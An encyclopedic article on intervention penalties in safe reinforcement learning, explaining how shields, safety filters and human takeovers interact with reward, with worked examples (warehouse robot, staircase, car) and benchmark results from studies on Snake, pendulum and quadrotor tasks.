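# Penalizing safety interventions during training so that an agent learns the constraint

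## Safety layers, overrides and what they cost

An intervention penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward during training whenever a safety mechanism overrides the agent's choice of action. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error. A robot arm can break itself or hurt a worker while it explores, so engineers often put a safety layer between the learning program and the machine. This layer, which may be a shield, a safety filter or a human supervisor, stops dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. It prevents accidents, but it also restricts the agent, takes resources to run, and can leave the agent with habits that would be dangerous without it. Researchers add the penalty in the hope that the agent will learn to stay within the limits by itself, so that they can later loosen or remove the layer.

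### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, s, and chooses an action, a. The world then moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward, r. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory article in Communications of the ACM, uses a delivery drone as its example. The state is the drone's position on a grid, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. The drone earns a reward for reaching its target and loses a little for every step and for any collision.

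The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, and training changes the policy so as to raise the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward received now.

Many algorithms also learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts according to its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one common method, corrects the estimate after each step in proportion to the error

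r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. A cost charged at one step therefore lowers the value of the action that incurred it. Through the term Q(s′, a′) it also lowers, by degrees, the value of the actions that led there.

### One control step with a safety layer

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture under its aerospace name, run time assurance. The architecture splits a control system into a primary controller, which is designed for performance, and a separate mechanism that enforces safety. In a learning system, the policy is the primary controller. Engineers can verify the small safety mechanism without verifying a large neural network, and they don't need to repeat the work each time training changes the network.

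At each control step, the policy proposes an action based on the state, and the detector checks it before it is executed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the detector can verify the action as safe in that state and 0 if it cannot. The layer passes an action that scores 1 unchanged and blocks or replaces one that scores 0. Each training step therefore has a proposed action and an executed action. Of the two, only the executed action affects the next state and the reward, but the designer has to decide which one the learning algorithm should credit with the reward.

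The detector has to check further ahead than the next instant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/2b metres to stop from speed v, so its state is safe only if the wall is at least that far away. With b = 5 and ten metres to go, the limit is 10 metres per second. An action is safe if it leads to a state from which the agent can still stay safe.

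Engineers can check whether an action is safe in several ways. They can compute the safe region in advance and check whether the next state lies inside it. They can also simulate the backup policy from that state and approve the action if the path avoids danger and ends somewhere harmless, such as a standstill. If the world has finitely many states, a shield can work backward from the forbidden states and mark every state from which bad luck or an adversary could force the agent into one of them. When no action is risk-free, the detector computes the lowest achievable probability of disaster within a fixed number of steps after the action, and approves the action if that probability is below a threshold.

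According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, a safety filter must finish within a single control period, work from fresh estimates of the state, and have a feasible alternative ready, including a fallback in case its own optimization fails.

### Masking, replacement, projection and human takeover

In action masking, the layer gives the policy a list of the actions that pass the check, and the policy chooses only from that list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on shields for learning agents, calls this preemptive shielding. The layer sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. If a drone's policy gives north a probability of 0.5, east 0.3 and south 0.2, and north leads into a building, the masked policy gives east 0.6 and south 0.4. Masking suits small sets of discrete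 actions, because the detector has to check each one at every step. Since masking leaves no overridden proposal to penalize, a penalty has to depend on something else, such as how far the mask has narrowed the choice.

Replacement lets the policy propose any action and substitutes another when the proposal fails the check. The substitute may be a random safe action, but more often it comes from a backup policy, and it need not resemble the proposal. The F-16 fighter has such a layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, though its primary controller is a human pilot. The system's only backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 it recovered the jet of a student who had passed out in a turn. Some replacement layers return control as soon as the state is safe again. Others keep the backup policy in charge until a separate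 condition is met, such as a human operator having looked at the problem.

Projection replaces an action that fails the check with the nearest action that passes. Safety filters in control engineering usually use this method, which requires actions with a measurable distance between them, such as speeds or motor forces. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions under which h falls no faster than αh, for some constant α, so the system must slow down as it nears the edge. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy sets its speed v toward a wall, and h is the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ 0.5h. Two metres from the wall, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 metres per second unchanged and reduces proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per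 second to 1.

These methods can be combined. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) allows a proposed action if it satisfies the filter's learned safety check. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that does, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none within a fixed number of steps.

In human takeover, a person decides when to step in and supplies the action. Alshiekh and colleagues compare their shield to the teachers in earlier work, usually human, who advised a learning agent when either the teacher or the agent thought advice was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. A human supervisor can recognize dangers that nobody has written down as a formula. But supervisors apply no fixed threshold, and two of them may well disagree about the same manoeuvre.

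### What the layer takes away

The most direct drawback is lost freedom of action, because a detector that must never approve a dangerous action will also reject some harmless ones. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the detector usually cannot compute exactly where an action will lead, so it computes a larger set of states that is certain to contain the true outcome and rejects the action if any state in that set is unsafe. The warehouse robot's filter is similarly restrictive. It cuts the robot's speed to a third, even though a robot that can stop instantly would move only 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second at 3 metres per second, leaving 1.7 metres to spare. With a cautious enough detector, the agent can do only trivial things, such as, in Krasowski and colleagues' example, leaving a car at the side of the road forever.

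How much needless interventions matter depends on the application. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small annoyance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone in the doorway. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements, and Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

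A strict safety standard also limits an agent's freedom, even when the detector is accurate. In one of the drone examples in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that tolerates no risk sends the drone the long way round a building. A shield with a risk threshold of 3 percent lets it take the shorter route between the buildings, a little further from the walls than it would otherwise fly.

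Corrections can also be rough. A layer that switches between the policy and a backup policy may do so rapidly and repeatedly, which wears out motors and, in a car whose safety layer can only brake at full force, alarms the passengers. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trace this chattering to controllers designed without regard to the filter. The controller keeps driving the machine toward the constraint and the filter keeps stopping it, so the machine oscillates. Projection gives smoother corrections than switching but takes more computation. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters still intervene in an all-or-nothing way. Backup policies are also usually less efficient at the task itself, as Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) note in *Ablation Study of How Run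 Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*.

Running the layer also takes computation, communication and sometimes human labor. For a team of robots that must avoid one another, the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the team's size, from 3 pairs for three robots to 190 for twenty. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a central filter for twenty robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the control period, while the trained policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter also needs every robot's state and proposed action in one place, which requires constant communication. Aircraft and spacecraft have tight limits on the size, weight and power of onboard computers, so they may have to use a cruder layer than the best available. A human supervisor must be paid and stay attentive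 for as long as the agent runs, including the long stretches in which nothing happens.

The last side effect, which is harder to see while the layer is on, is what Hamilton and colleagues describe as the agent becoming dependent on the layer. When the warehouse robot is two metres from the wall, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 3 metres per second all lead to the same speed, next state and reward, so an algorithm that credits the reward to the proposal will assign all three the same value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. A policy that proposes 3 metres per second all the way to the wall does as well in training as one that slows down, but it crashes when the filter is switched off. Gadipudi and colleagues point out that the filter also prevents close calls, so the training data contain hardly any states near a collision and the policy gets no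 practice in escaping from them.

### Charging for overrides

The intervention penalty goes at this blind spot directly. In general form, the agent receives

r′ = r − λc(a, aₑ),

where a is the proposed action, aₑ the executed one, c a measure of the override and λ a weight that the designer chooses. The measure may be simply 1 for every override and 0 otherwise, or it may grow with the size of the correction. If c is the squared difference in speed, the robot's proposal of 1 metre per second costs nothing, 1.5 costs 0.25λ and 3 costs 4λ. The three proposals still lead to the same motion, but they no longer earn the same reward, and the agent has a reason to propose the speed that it is going to get anyway.

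Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalize corrections during training but keep the filter running afterwards, so that the policy and filter work together more smoothly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a permanent filter need not reduce long-run performance. A more ambitious proposal is to use the filter only during training, to teach the policy the constraint. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy trained with filtering alone may never learn to keep to the constraint without the filter. They therefore train with both the filter and a safety term in the reward, then deploy the policy without the filter.

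A removal test can show whether the agent keeps to the constraint without the safety layer, in the situations the test covers. The trained policy runs with the layer disabled or set only to record the interventions it would have made. Penalizing interventions during training gives some reason to expect that the agent will keep to the constraint, but this depends on the layer's detector, because the agent receives no penalty for dangers the detector misses.

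An agent can learn to act safely without the safety layer and still not regain the freedom the layer took away. The penalty applies to every override, including false alarms, so the agent can also learn to avoid safe actions that the layer blocks. A warehouse robot that had learned the rule v ≤ 0.5h perfectly would never touch the wall, even without its filter, but it would keep to the filter's speed limit. Removing the filter would save computing time but would not make the robot faster. If the robot did speed up, an observer would have to find out whether it had learned where the real danger begins or had failed to learn the constraint.

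## What the learning algorithm records when an action is overridden

After an ordinary step, a reinforcement learning algorithm stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, action, reward and next state. Training adjusts the policy or the value function to fit many such records. When a safety layer overrides an action, the algorithm has two actions, the proposed action a and the executed action aₑ, but only one reward and one next state. The designer can credit the outcome to either action or to both, and can first subtract a penalty from the reward. These choices determine whether training discourages the agent from proposing actions that the safety layer blocks.

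In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues described a shield that replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. The agent always credits the executed action with the reward it earned, but it can treat the blocked action in two ways. In the punished variant, the agent assigns the blocked action a negative reward, and so learns that the action is bad in that state without ever carrying it out. In the unpunished variant, the agent gives the blocked action the same reward as the executed one. Its best policy may then include unsafe proposals, which do no harm as long as the shield replaces each of them with a safe action.

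Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield has to stay on after learning in both variants. The unpunished agent never had to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and although the punished agent did have to, its final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid them all.

Their experiments tested how well the agents did the task with the shield on. In one, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions in order while an opponent circled the centre. Some agents submitted a ranked list of three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one, so a single step could update the values of up to four actions. Only the agent with a three-action list and no punishment found the best path. On a smaller grid with bombs, however, an agent with a three-action list and punishment reached the maximum reward. The punishment therefore had no consistent effect on task performance, and these runs don't show how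 the punished or unpunished agents would have acted without the shield.

### Four recording schemes

Krasowski and colleagues sorted the options into four schemes. In the table, c is again the measure of the override and λ is the weight of the penalty.

| Scheme | Krasowski and colleagues' name | Stored after an override |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, ordinary reward | naive | (s, a, r, s′) |
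| Executed action, ordinary reward | safe action | (s, aₑ, r, s′) |
| Proposed action, reduced reward | adaption penalty | (s, a, r − λc, s′) |
| Both records | both | (s, a, r − λc, s′) and (s, aₑ, r, s′) |

When the layer does not intervene, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so all four schemes record the same thing. Alshiekh and colleagues' punished variant stores both records.

An example shows what a robot learns under each scheme. The robot stands at the top of a staircase and can go forward or turn. The shield replaces "forward" with "turn". Turning earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 9. The algorithm starts with a value of 0 for both actions, and the robot happens to propose going forward.

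Under the naive scheme, the value of going forward rises to 9, because each time the robot proposes going forward, the shield makes it turn instead and it receives the reward for turning. If the robot ever proposes turning, the value of turning also rises to 9, and the two actions tie. A robot that always picks the action with the highest value may never propose turning. It looks competent during training but goes down the stairs when the shield is switched off.

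Whether a blocked proposal is worth as much as the best safe action depends on what the layer substitutes. If the layer picks a safe action at random, a blocked proposal is worth the average of the safe actions, which is less than the best of them, so a naive agent gains by proposing the best safe action itself. It gains nothing when the replacement is already the best action available, as in the staircase example, or when a filter projects the proposal onto a limit that the agent would do best to reach anyway.

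If the algorithm records the executed action, the value of turning climbs to 9 and the value of going forward stays at 0. The robot now prefers to turn, but only because the starting value was low. If both actions had started at 20, going forward would have kept that value permanently, because it would never appear in the records, and the robot would have kept proposing it. A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so it estimates the value of a blocked action from its experience with similar ones, and the estimate can be too high or too low. The agent learns that the replacement is good but nothing about its own proposal. Some algorithms have even been proven to ignore overrides.

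With a penalty of 5 on the proposed action, the value of going forward settles at 9 − 5 = 4. The robot must still try turning on its own, because turning has a value of 0 until the robot tries it, so going forward looks better. Once the robot has found that turning is worth 9, it has a reason to stop proposing the staircase. Any positive penalty would break the tie in this example, but the size of the penalty matters in less simple cases.

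Storing both records removes the wait. A single override moves the value of going forward toward 4 and the value of turning toward 9.

The two schemes that record the executed action have a drawback with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for example, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This update assumes that the current policy chose the action, but a safety layer may supply one that the policy would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions from any source.

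Researchers had not settled on one scheme when Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the field. Of the 17 general-purpose methods in their overview that replace or project actions, six penalized the proposed action, five used the naive scheme and two recorded the executed action. The other four used a special algorithm, applied the layer only after training or had no entry for the scheme.

### Snakes trained with and without a shield

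Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether feedback about blocked actions teaches an agent to do without its shield. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting the other snake off. The players tie if the snakes' heads collide.

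The agent chooses a corridor at each crossing. Before it gets there, the shield computes each corridor's collision risk and blocks the corridors whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all of them exceed it, the safest one stays open. The strict shield had a threshold of 1 percent and the permissive one a threshold of 50 percent.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes a blocked action that could be penalized. Könighofer and colleagues solve this with a method they call an informed shield, which gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. Q-learning can use this feedback because it keeps an estimate for each action and can correct the estimates for actions the agent didn't take.

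A deep Q-learning agent, which estimates action values with a neural network, trained for 270,000 steps under two reward schemes and in four settings: without a shield, with a strict shield that gave no feedback, with a strict informed shield and with a permissive informed shield. The conservative agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. The reckless agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for any win, including by cutting off its opponent, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. The second scheme rewards risk because a snake has to get close to its opponent to cut it off.

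During training, all the shielded agents collected more reward than the unshielded one. But every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and ran the current policy through 1,000 games without a shield, and in these tests the agents that had never had a shield earned more and collided less. The conservative agent collided markedly less often when trained with the strict informed shield than with no feedback, while the permissive informed shield brought no such improvement. The reckless agent trained without a shield led the others by an even wider margin.

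At the end of training, they ran each of the reckless agents through 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
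| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

When tested without a shield for 1,000 games each, the agent trained with a shield but no feedback won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. A penalty of −100 per blocked action narrowed that gap by 78 wins with the strict shield and 43 with the permissive one. Chance alone could explain the 35-win difference between the two penalized agents, but it is unlikely to explain the 94-win gap between the strict-shield penalized agent and the agent trained without a shield. When tested with a shield, all four agents performed about equally well.

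The agent without feedback did badly because it had never experienced the crashes that the shield prevented. An unshielded snake loses the game and 100 points when it crashes, and it learns from the loss. The shield keeps the snake from crashing, so the training data contains no evidence that the corridors closed by the shield are dangerous. As Könighofer and colleagues put it, an unsafe action can then look like a safe alternative. This is the staircase problem under the executed-action scheme, with a neural network estimating values that no data has corrected.

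It is less clear why the informed agents also fell short. Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield looks many steps ahead and penalizes the agent for a turn that could lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized at the collision itself. The network may have difficulty connecting the turn with the danger. The fixed size of the penalty may have made things worse. Under the strict shield, a corridor with a 2 percent risk of collision drew the same penalty as one with a certain collision, while an unshielded agent's average penalty grows with the risk it takes. The informed agent could learn which turns the shield blocks but not how dangerous the blocked and allowed turns are, and a snake that wins by taking risks needs that information.

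Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it. This fits their results, although their unshielded agent learned from thousands of crashes, which are acceptable for a simulated snake but not for a robot arm.

### The benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared all four schemes on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained agents with continuous-action PPO, discrete-action PPO, and the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. They trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds. The safety layer used either projection or replacement with a random safe action.

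The pendulum task was too easy to distinguish the schemes, since almost every agent learned to balance the pendulum with hardly any interventions. The exception was PPO with projection when it recorded the executed action. In test episodes, the filter corrected 76 percent of this agent's steps with continuous actions and 28 percent with discrete ones.

The differences were clearer on the quadrotor. The next table averages Krasowski and colleagues' results from 30 test episodes with the layer on, separately for the two versions of PPO and the three off-policy algorithms. Each cell gives the share of steps on which the layer intervened, followed by the return (closer to zero is better).

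| Recorded after an override | PPO, random replacement | PPO, projection | Off-policy, random replacement | Off-policy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, ordinary reward | 13%, −0.26 | 47%, −0.33 | 6%, −0.13 | 30%, −0.18 |
| Executed action, ordinary reward | 84%, −0.43 | 71%, −0.44 | 4%, −0.13 | 26%, −0.15 |
| Proposed action, reduced reward | 5%, −0.20 | 23%, −0.29 | 6%, −0.14 | 25%, −0.15 |
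| Both records | 37%, −0.37 | 37%, −0.37 | 4%, −0.15 | 26%, −0.15 |

For PPO, penalizing the proposed action worked best with both kinds of layer, and recording only the executed action did very badly. In that case, the layer overrode the agents on most steps, and they hardly seem to have learned the task. Storing both records was better than storing the executed action alone, but still worse than using only the penalty. The likely cause is that PPO assumes the actions it learns from were chosen by its own policy.

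The off-policy algorithms were much less sensitive to the choice of scheme. With random replacement, the four schemes differed by no more than 2 percentage points in interventions and 0.02 in return. With projection, the naive scheme did slightly worse than the other three, which were nearly equal. For both groups of algorithms, the naive scheme also did worse with projection than with random replacement, as one would expect if projection makes the substitute more closely related to the blocked proposal.

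Results varied widely around these averages. For DQN with projection, interventions fell from 12 percent of steps under the naive scheme to almost none with the penalty. For SAC, the filter corrected 52 percent of steps without the penalty and 49 percent with it. A penalty therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stop relying on its safety layer, even in a simple simulated task.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalizing the proposed action where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They used a constant penalty, but caution that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that the scheme may fail if the agent exploits the reward.

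The benchmark did not test the agents trained with a layer after removing it, but the intervention rate is a partial substitute. If the layer never intervenes in an episode, switching it off would not have changed that episode. The intervention rate rounded to zero for PPO with discrete actions, a penalty and random replacement, and for DQN with a penalty. An agent whose layer corrects half its steps would behave differently without it.

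Three quadrotor agents trained without a layer, using continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC, had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent, so they had not learned the constraint from their own accidents. An agent can do that only if accidents lower its reward. A snake that crashed lost 100 points, but the quadrotor's base reward depended only on its distance from the target state and the effort it used, with no penalty for leaving the safe region. When an intervention penalty was added, it was the only part of the reward that reflected the constraint. Even so, PPO with discrete actions learned to fly without violations when trained without a layer, and its return of −0.11 equalled that of the best PPO agent trained with one.

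### Filters inside the policy and penalties outside the reward

The four schemes treat the safety layer as part of the environment, so the agent proposes an action and observes the result. A filter that projects actions can also be the last stage of the policy. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one, and uses this to update the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares the two arrangements. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both, but they are affected differently by action aliasing, where several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action.

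When the warehouse robot's filter cuts a proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second to 1, a slightly higher or lower proposal would change nothing, so the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposal is zero. An algorithm that differentiates through the filter therefore gets no indication of which way to move the proposal. If the filter is instead treated as part of the environment, the algorithm has to learn from its records that all these proposals are worth the same, and it learns this only approximately. In the experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. Adding a penalty on the correction largely fixed this, and the improved version matched or outperformed its counterpart across a range of tasks.

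Recent systems differ in what they record. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems such as humanoid robots, trains its task policy with PPO on the proposed action and the ordinary reward. It omits any safety term so that nothing competes with the task, and it keeps the filter in use after training. *SAFTER* (2026) stores the executed action, which suits its off-policy algorithm, and computes its policy updates through the filter. Neither directly penalizes the agent for proposing an unsafe action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* describes a problem this can cause with a conventional filter that switches to a fixed fallback. Once the filter intervenes, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

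Two other designs store both the proposed and executed actions but do not change the reward. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value function learns only from executed actions. When the algorithm estimates the value of the next state, it first passes the policy's next proposal through the filter, so it never relies on the value of an action the filter would not allow. A separate term in the policy's training objective penalizes proposals that violate the filter's constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds to PPO a similar term that pulls each proposal toward the action the filter would execute.

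A penalty in the reward also counts against the earlier actions that led to the override. A warehouse robot trained this way might take a longer route to avoid a narrow aisle where the filter often steps in. A term outside the reward that only compares the proposed action with the executed one doesn't give the robot this reason to avoid the aisle, but teaches it to drive through at the speed the filter allows.

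## The form and size of the penalty

A designer who puts the penalty in the reward has to decide what to penalize and by how much. A fixed penalty λ per overridden step gives the agent an incentive to reduce the number of overrides but not their size. A penalty that grows with the correction can use either the distance between the proposed and executed actions or its square. The table applies all three penalties to the warehouse robot two metres from the wall, where the filter limits its speed to 1 metre per second.

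| Proposed speed (m/s) | Fixed charge | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | λ | 0.1λ | 0.01λ |
| 1.5 | λ | 0.5λ | 0.25λ |
| 3 | λ | 2λ | 4λ |

A fixed penalty is the same whether a robot proposes 3 metres per second or 2.9, so small changes to its policy bring no improvement until a proposal happens to fall within the limit. The other two forms shrink with every move toward the limit, though the squared form shrinks only slightly once the proposal is close. Under the squared form, a robot that always proposes 1.1 metres per second receives almost no penalty with the filter on, yet it would exceed the limit at every step without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites two earlier studies, one of them the quadrotor work of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, in support of penalties that grow with the correction. Agents trained with such penalties often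 did better than agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use the plain distance:

r′ = r − ‖a − aₑ‖

Dyna-SAuR trains a model of the system's dynamics, then a safety filter, then a control policy, and repeats the cycle with new data. It stores the proposed action with the reduced reward to train the policy, and the executed action with the ordinary reward to train the dynamics model, because the executed action is the one that moved the system. The penalty formula has no weight λ, and every component of an action lies between −1 and 1. The penalty for an override is therefore at most 2 on the cart-and-pole task, which has one action component, and at most about 4.9 on a simulated walker with six. How heavy this penalty is depends on the size of the task reward.

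Dyna-SAuR's filter also blocks actions whose outcome the model cannot yet predict, so early in training the agent is penalized for many proposals that may be harmless. As the model improves, the filter permits more. The method then retrains the policy from scratch with no stored experience, so penalties from an older, stricter filter do not carry over. On both tasks, Eisele and colleagues counted at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than with the methods they compared it to. However, they kept the filter on, and their main ablation varied the filter's design, so the ablation does not show how much the penalty contributed.

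### Charging once per override

An override can last many steps. If a backup controller brakes the robot for 20 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 2, even though the agent may have made only one bad decision. The designer can instead subtract λ from the reward only on the first step of each override. The reward then depends on whether the layer also intervened on the previous step, so the agent can predict it only if its observations show whether an override is already under way.

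Penalizing each override once, regardless of its length, suits a safety layer that keeps control until the danger has passed. It suits a projection filter badly, because a longer override adds no further penalty. A robot that proposed full speed all the way to the wall would be penalized once, while a robot that corrected itself and then made another mistake would be penalized twice.

The decision that caused an override may also come several steps before it. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation in which a person can take over from the robot, penalizes the steps just before each takeover. The last step gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get progressively smaller ones because it is less certain that they contributed. If the penalty halved with each step back, for example, the last three steps before a takeover would get penalties of λ/4, λ/2 and λ. *Res-HIL* penalizes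 only the first few takeovers in an episode, which keeps the total penalty from outweighing the reward for finishing the task but leaves later takeovers unpenalized.

When a human takes over, the exact timing of the penalty can matter a good deal. *ROVE* (2026) reports a test in which a humanoid robot learned to wipe a whiteboard. The success rate fell from 65 to 50 percent when the penalty was applied at the start of the takeover instead of after the operator had adjusted to the robot. The operator uses the first movements to get into position, and with the earlier penalty the algorithm treated them as part of the recovery. This result comes from a single task and may not apply to software shields, which need no time to get into position. Other methods for human takeovers base the penalty on how similar the agent's action is to the person's.

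### Why the penalty can change which policy is best

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and some additions are harmless in a precise sense. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described these in 1999 under the name potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward at each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the discounted additions are

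(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero where the episode ends. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return shifts equally and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every task.

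Suppose a narrow aisle in the warehouse has a potential of −5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the robot loses 5 when it enters the aisle and gets 5 back when it leaves. It does not get intervention penalties back. If the filter overrides the robot three times in the aisle, the robot loses 3λ in total, so a longer route around the aisle may become its best option.

The penalty is useful because it can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping can't do this, so if an agent does best by relying on its safety layer, shaping can only help it learn to do so faster. The difficulty is making the penalty favour the policy the designer wanted.

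### An illustration with a car

Imagine a car that loses 1 point for every second of its trip, with no discounting. Its policy can only brake gently, but its shield can brake hard. Somewhere on the route there is an obstacle. The shield also raises two false alarms on every trip, whatever the policy does. The car can behave in three ways:

- It can brake early for the obstacle. The trip takes 12 seconds, and the only overrides are the two false alarms.
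- It can drive on and rely on the shield to brake at the last moment. The trip takes 10 seconds, with three overrides.
- It can stay parked until the episode ends after 30 seconds, with no overrides.

With a penalty L for each override, the returns are −12 − 2L for careful driving, −10 − 3L for relying on the shield and −30 for parking.

| Penalty L | Careful driving | Relying on the shield | Parking | Best policy |
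|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −10 | −30 | Relying on the shield |
| 1 | −14 | −13 | −30 | Relying on the shield |
| 5 | −22 | −25 | −30 | Careful driving |
| 10 | −32 | −40 | −30 | Parking |

Careful driving scores better than reliance when the penalty L exceeds 2, because it takes two seconds longer but avoids one override. Parking scores better than careful driving when L exceeds 9, because the penalties for two false alarms then exceed the 18 seconds that parking adds. Only a penalty between 2 and 9 produces a car that drives and brakes for itself.

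At L = 1, the car would hit the obstacle without the shield. An observer could easily think that the penalty had worked, because with the shield the car finishes every trip without a collision and triggers three overrides, one more than a perfectly careful car would.

More false alarms make the penalty harder to set. If there are k of them on every trip, the returns become −12 − kL and −10 − (k + 1)L. The lower limit stays at 2, since relying on the shield still adds one override, but the upper limit falls to 18/k. With three false alarms the range is 2 to 6, and with six it is 2 to 3. With nine the limits meet, and with more than nine no penalty makes careful driving the best policy. The range would close sooner if careful driving set off more false alarms than reckless driving. A better detector widens the range, and so does lowering the return for inaction. For example, if the episode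 lasted 60 seconds, the upper limit with two false alarms would be 24.

One way to avoid penalizing false alarms is to base the penalty on violations. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, add a safety term that depends on the agent's expected long-run violations. For policies that never violate the constraint, this term is zero whatever its weight, and they prove that it doesn't change which of these policies is best. The careful car would then score −12 however often its shield misfired, and parking could never outscore it. But if a shield prevents every crash during training, there are no violations to penalize, so the car that relied on its shield would keep its −10 and outscore the careful car.

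### What happens as the weight grows

The car faces this problem because it can't avoid all the overrides. With a projection filter, an agent can always avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have executed anyway, so the best motion available under the filter remains the best at any penalty weight. In principle, a designer could set the weight as high as they liked.

In practice, the weight matters even with projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tests a penalty of w times the squared correction, with four values of the weight w. The table gives the average number of overrides per episode and the return for some of these runs. A2C, like PPO, is an on-policy algorithm.

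| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadrotor, TD3 | 194, −49 | 170, −50 | 64, −44 | 66, −43 | 46, −43 |
| Heating a building, TD3 | 17.2, −16.1 | 3.1, −18.7 | 0.4, −20.0 | 0, −23.1 | 0, −20.9 |
| Balancing a pendulum, TD3 | 0, −11.5 | 0, −13.2 | 0, −29.3 | 0.1, −23.3 | 0, −45.5 |
| Navigating past obstacles, A2C | 57, −19 | 66, −22 | 97, −41 | 100, −50 | 100, −56 |

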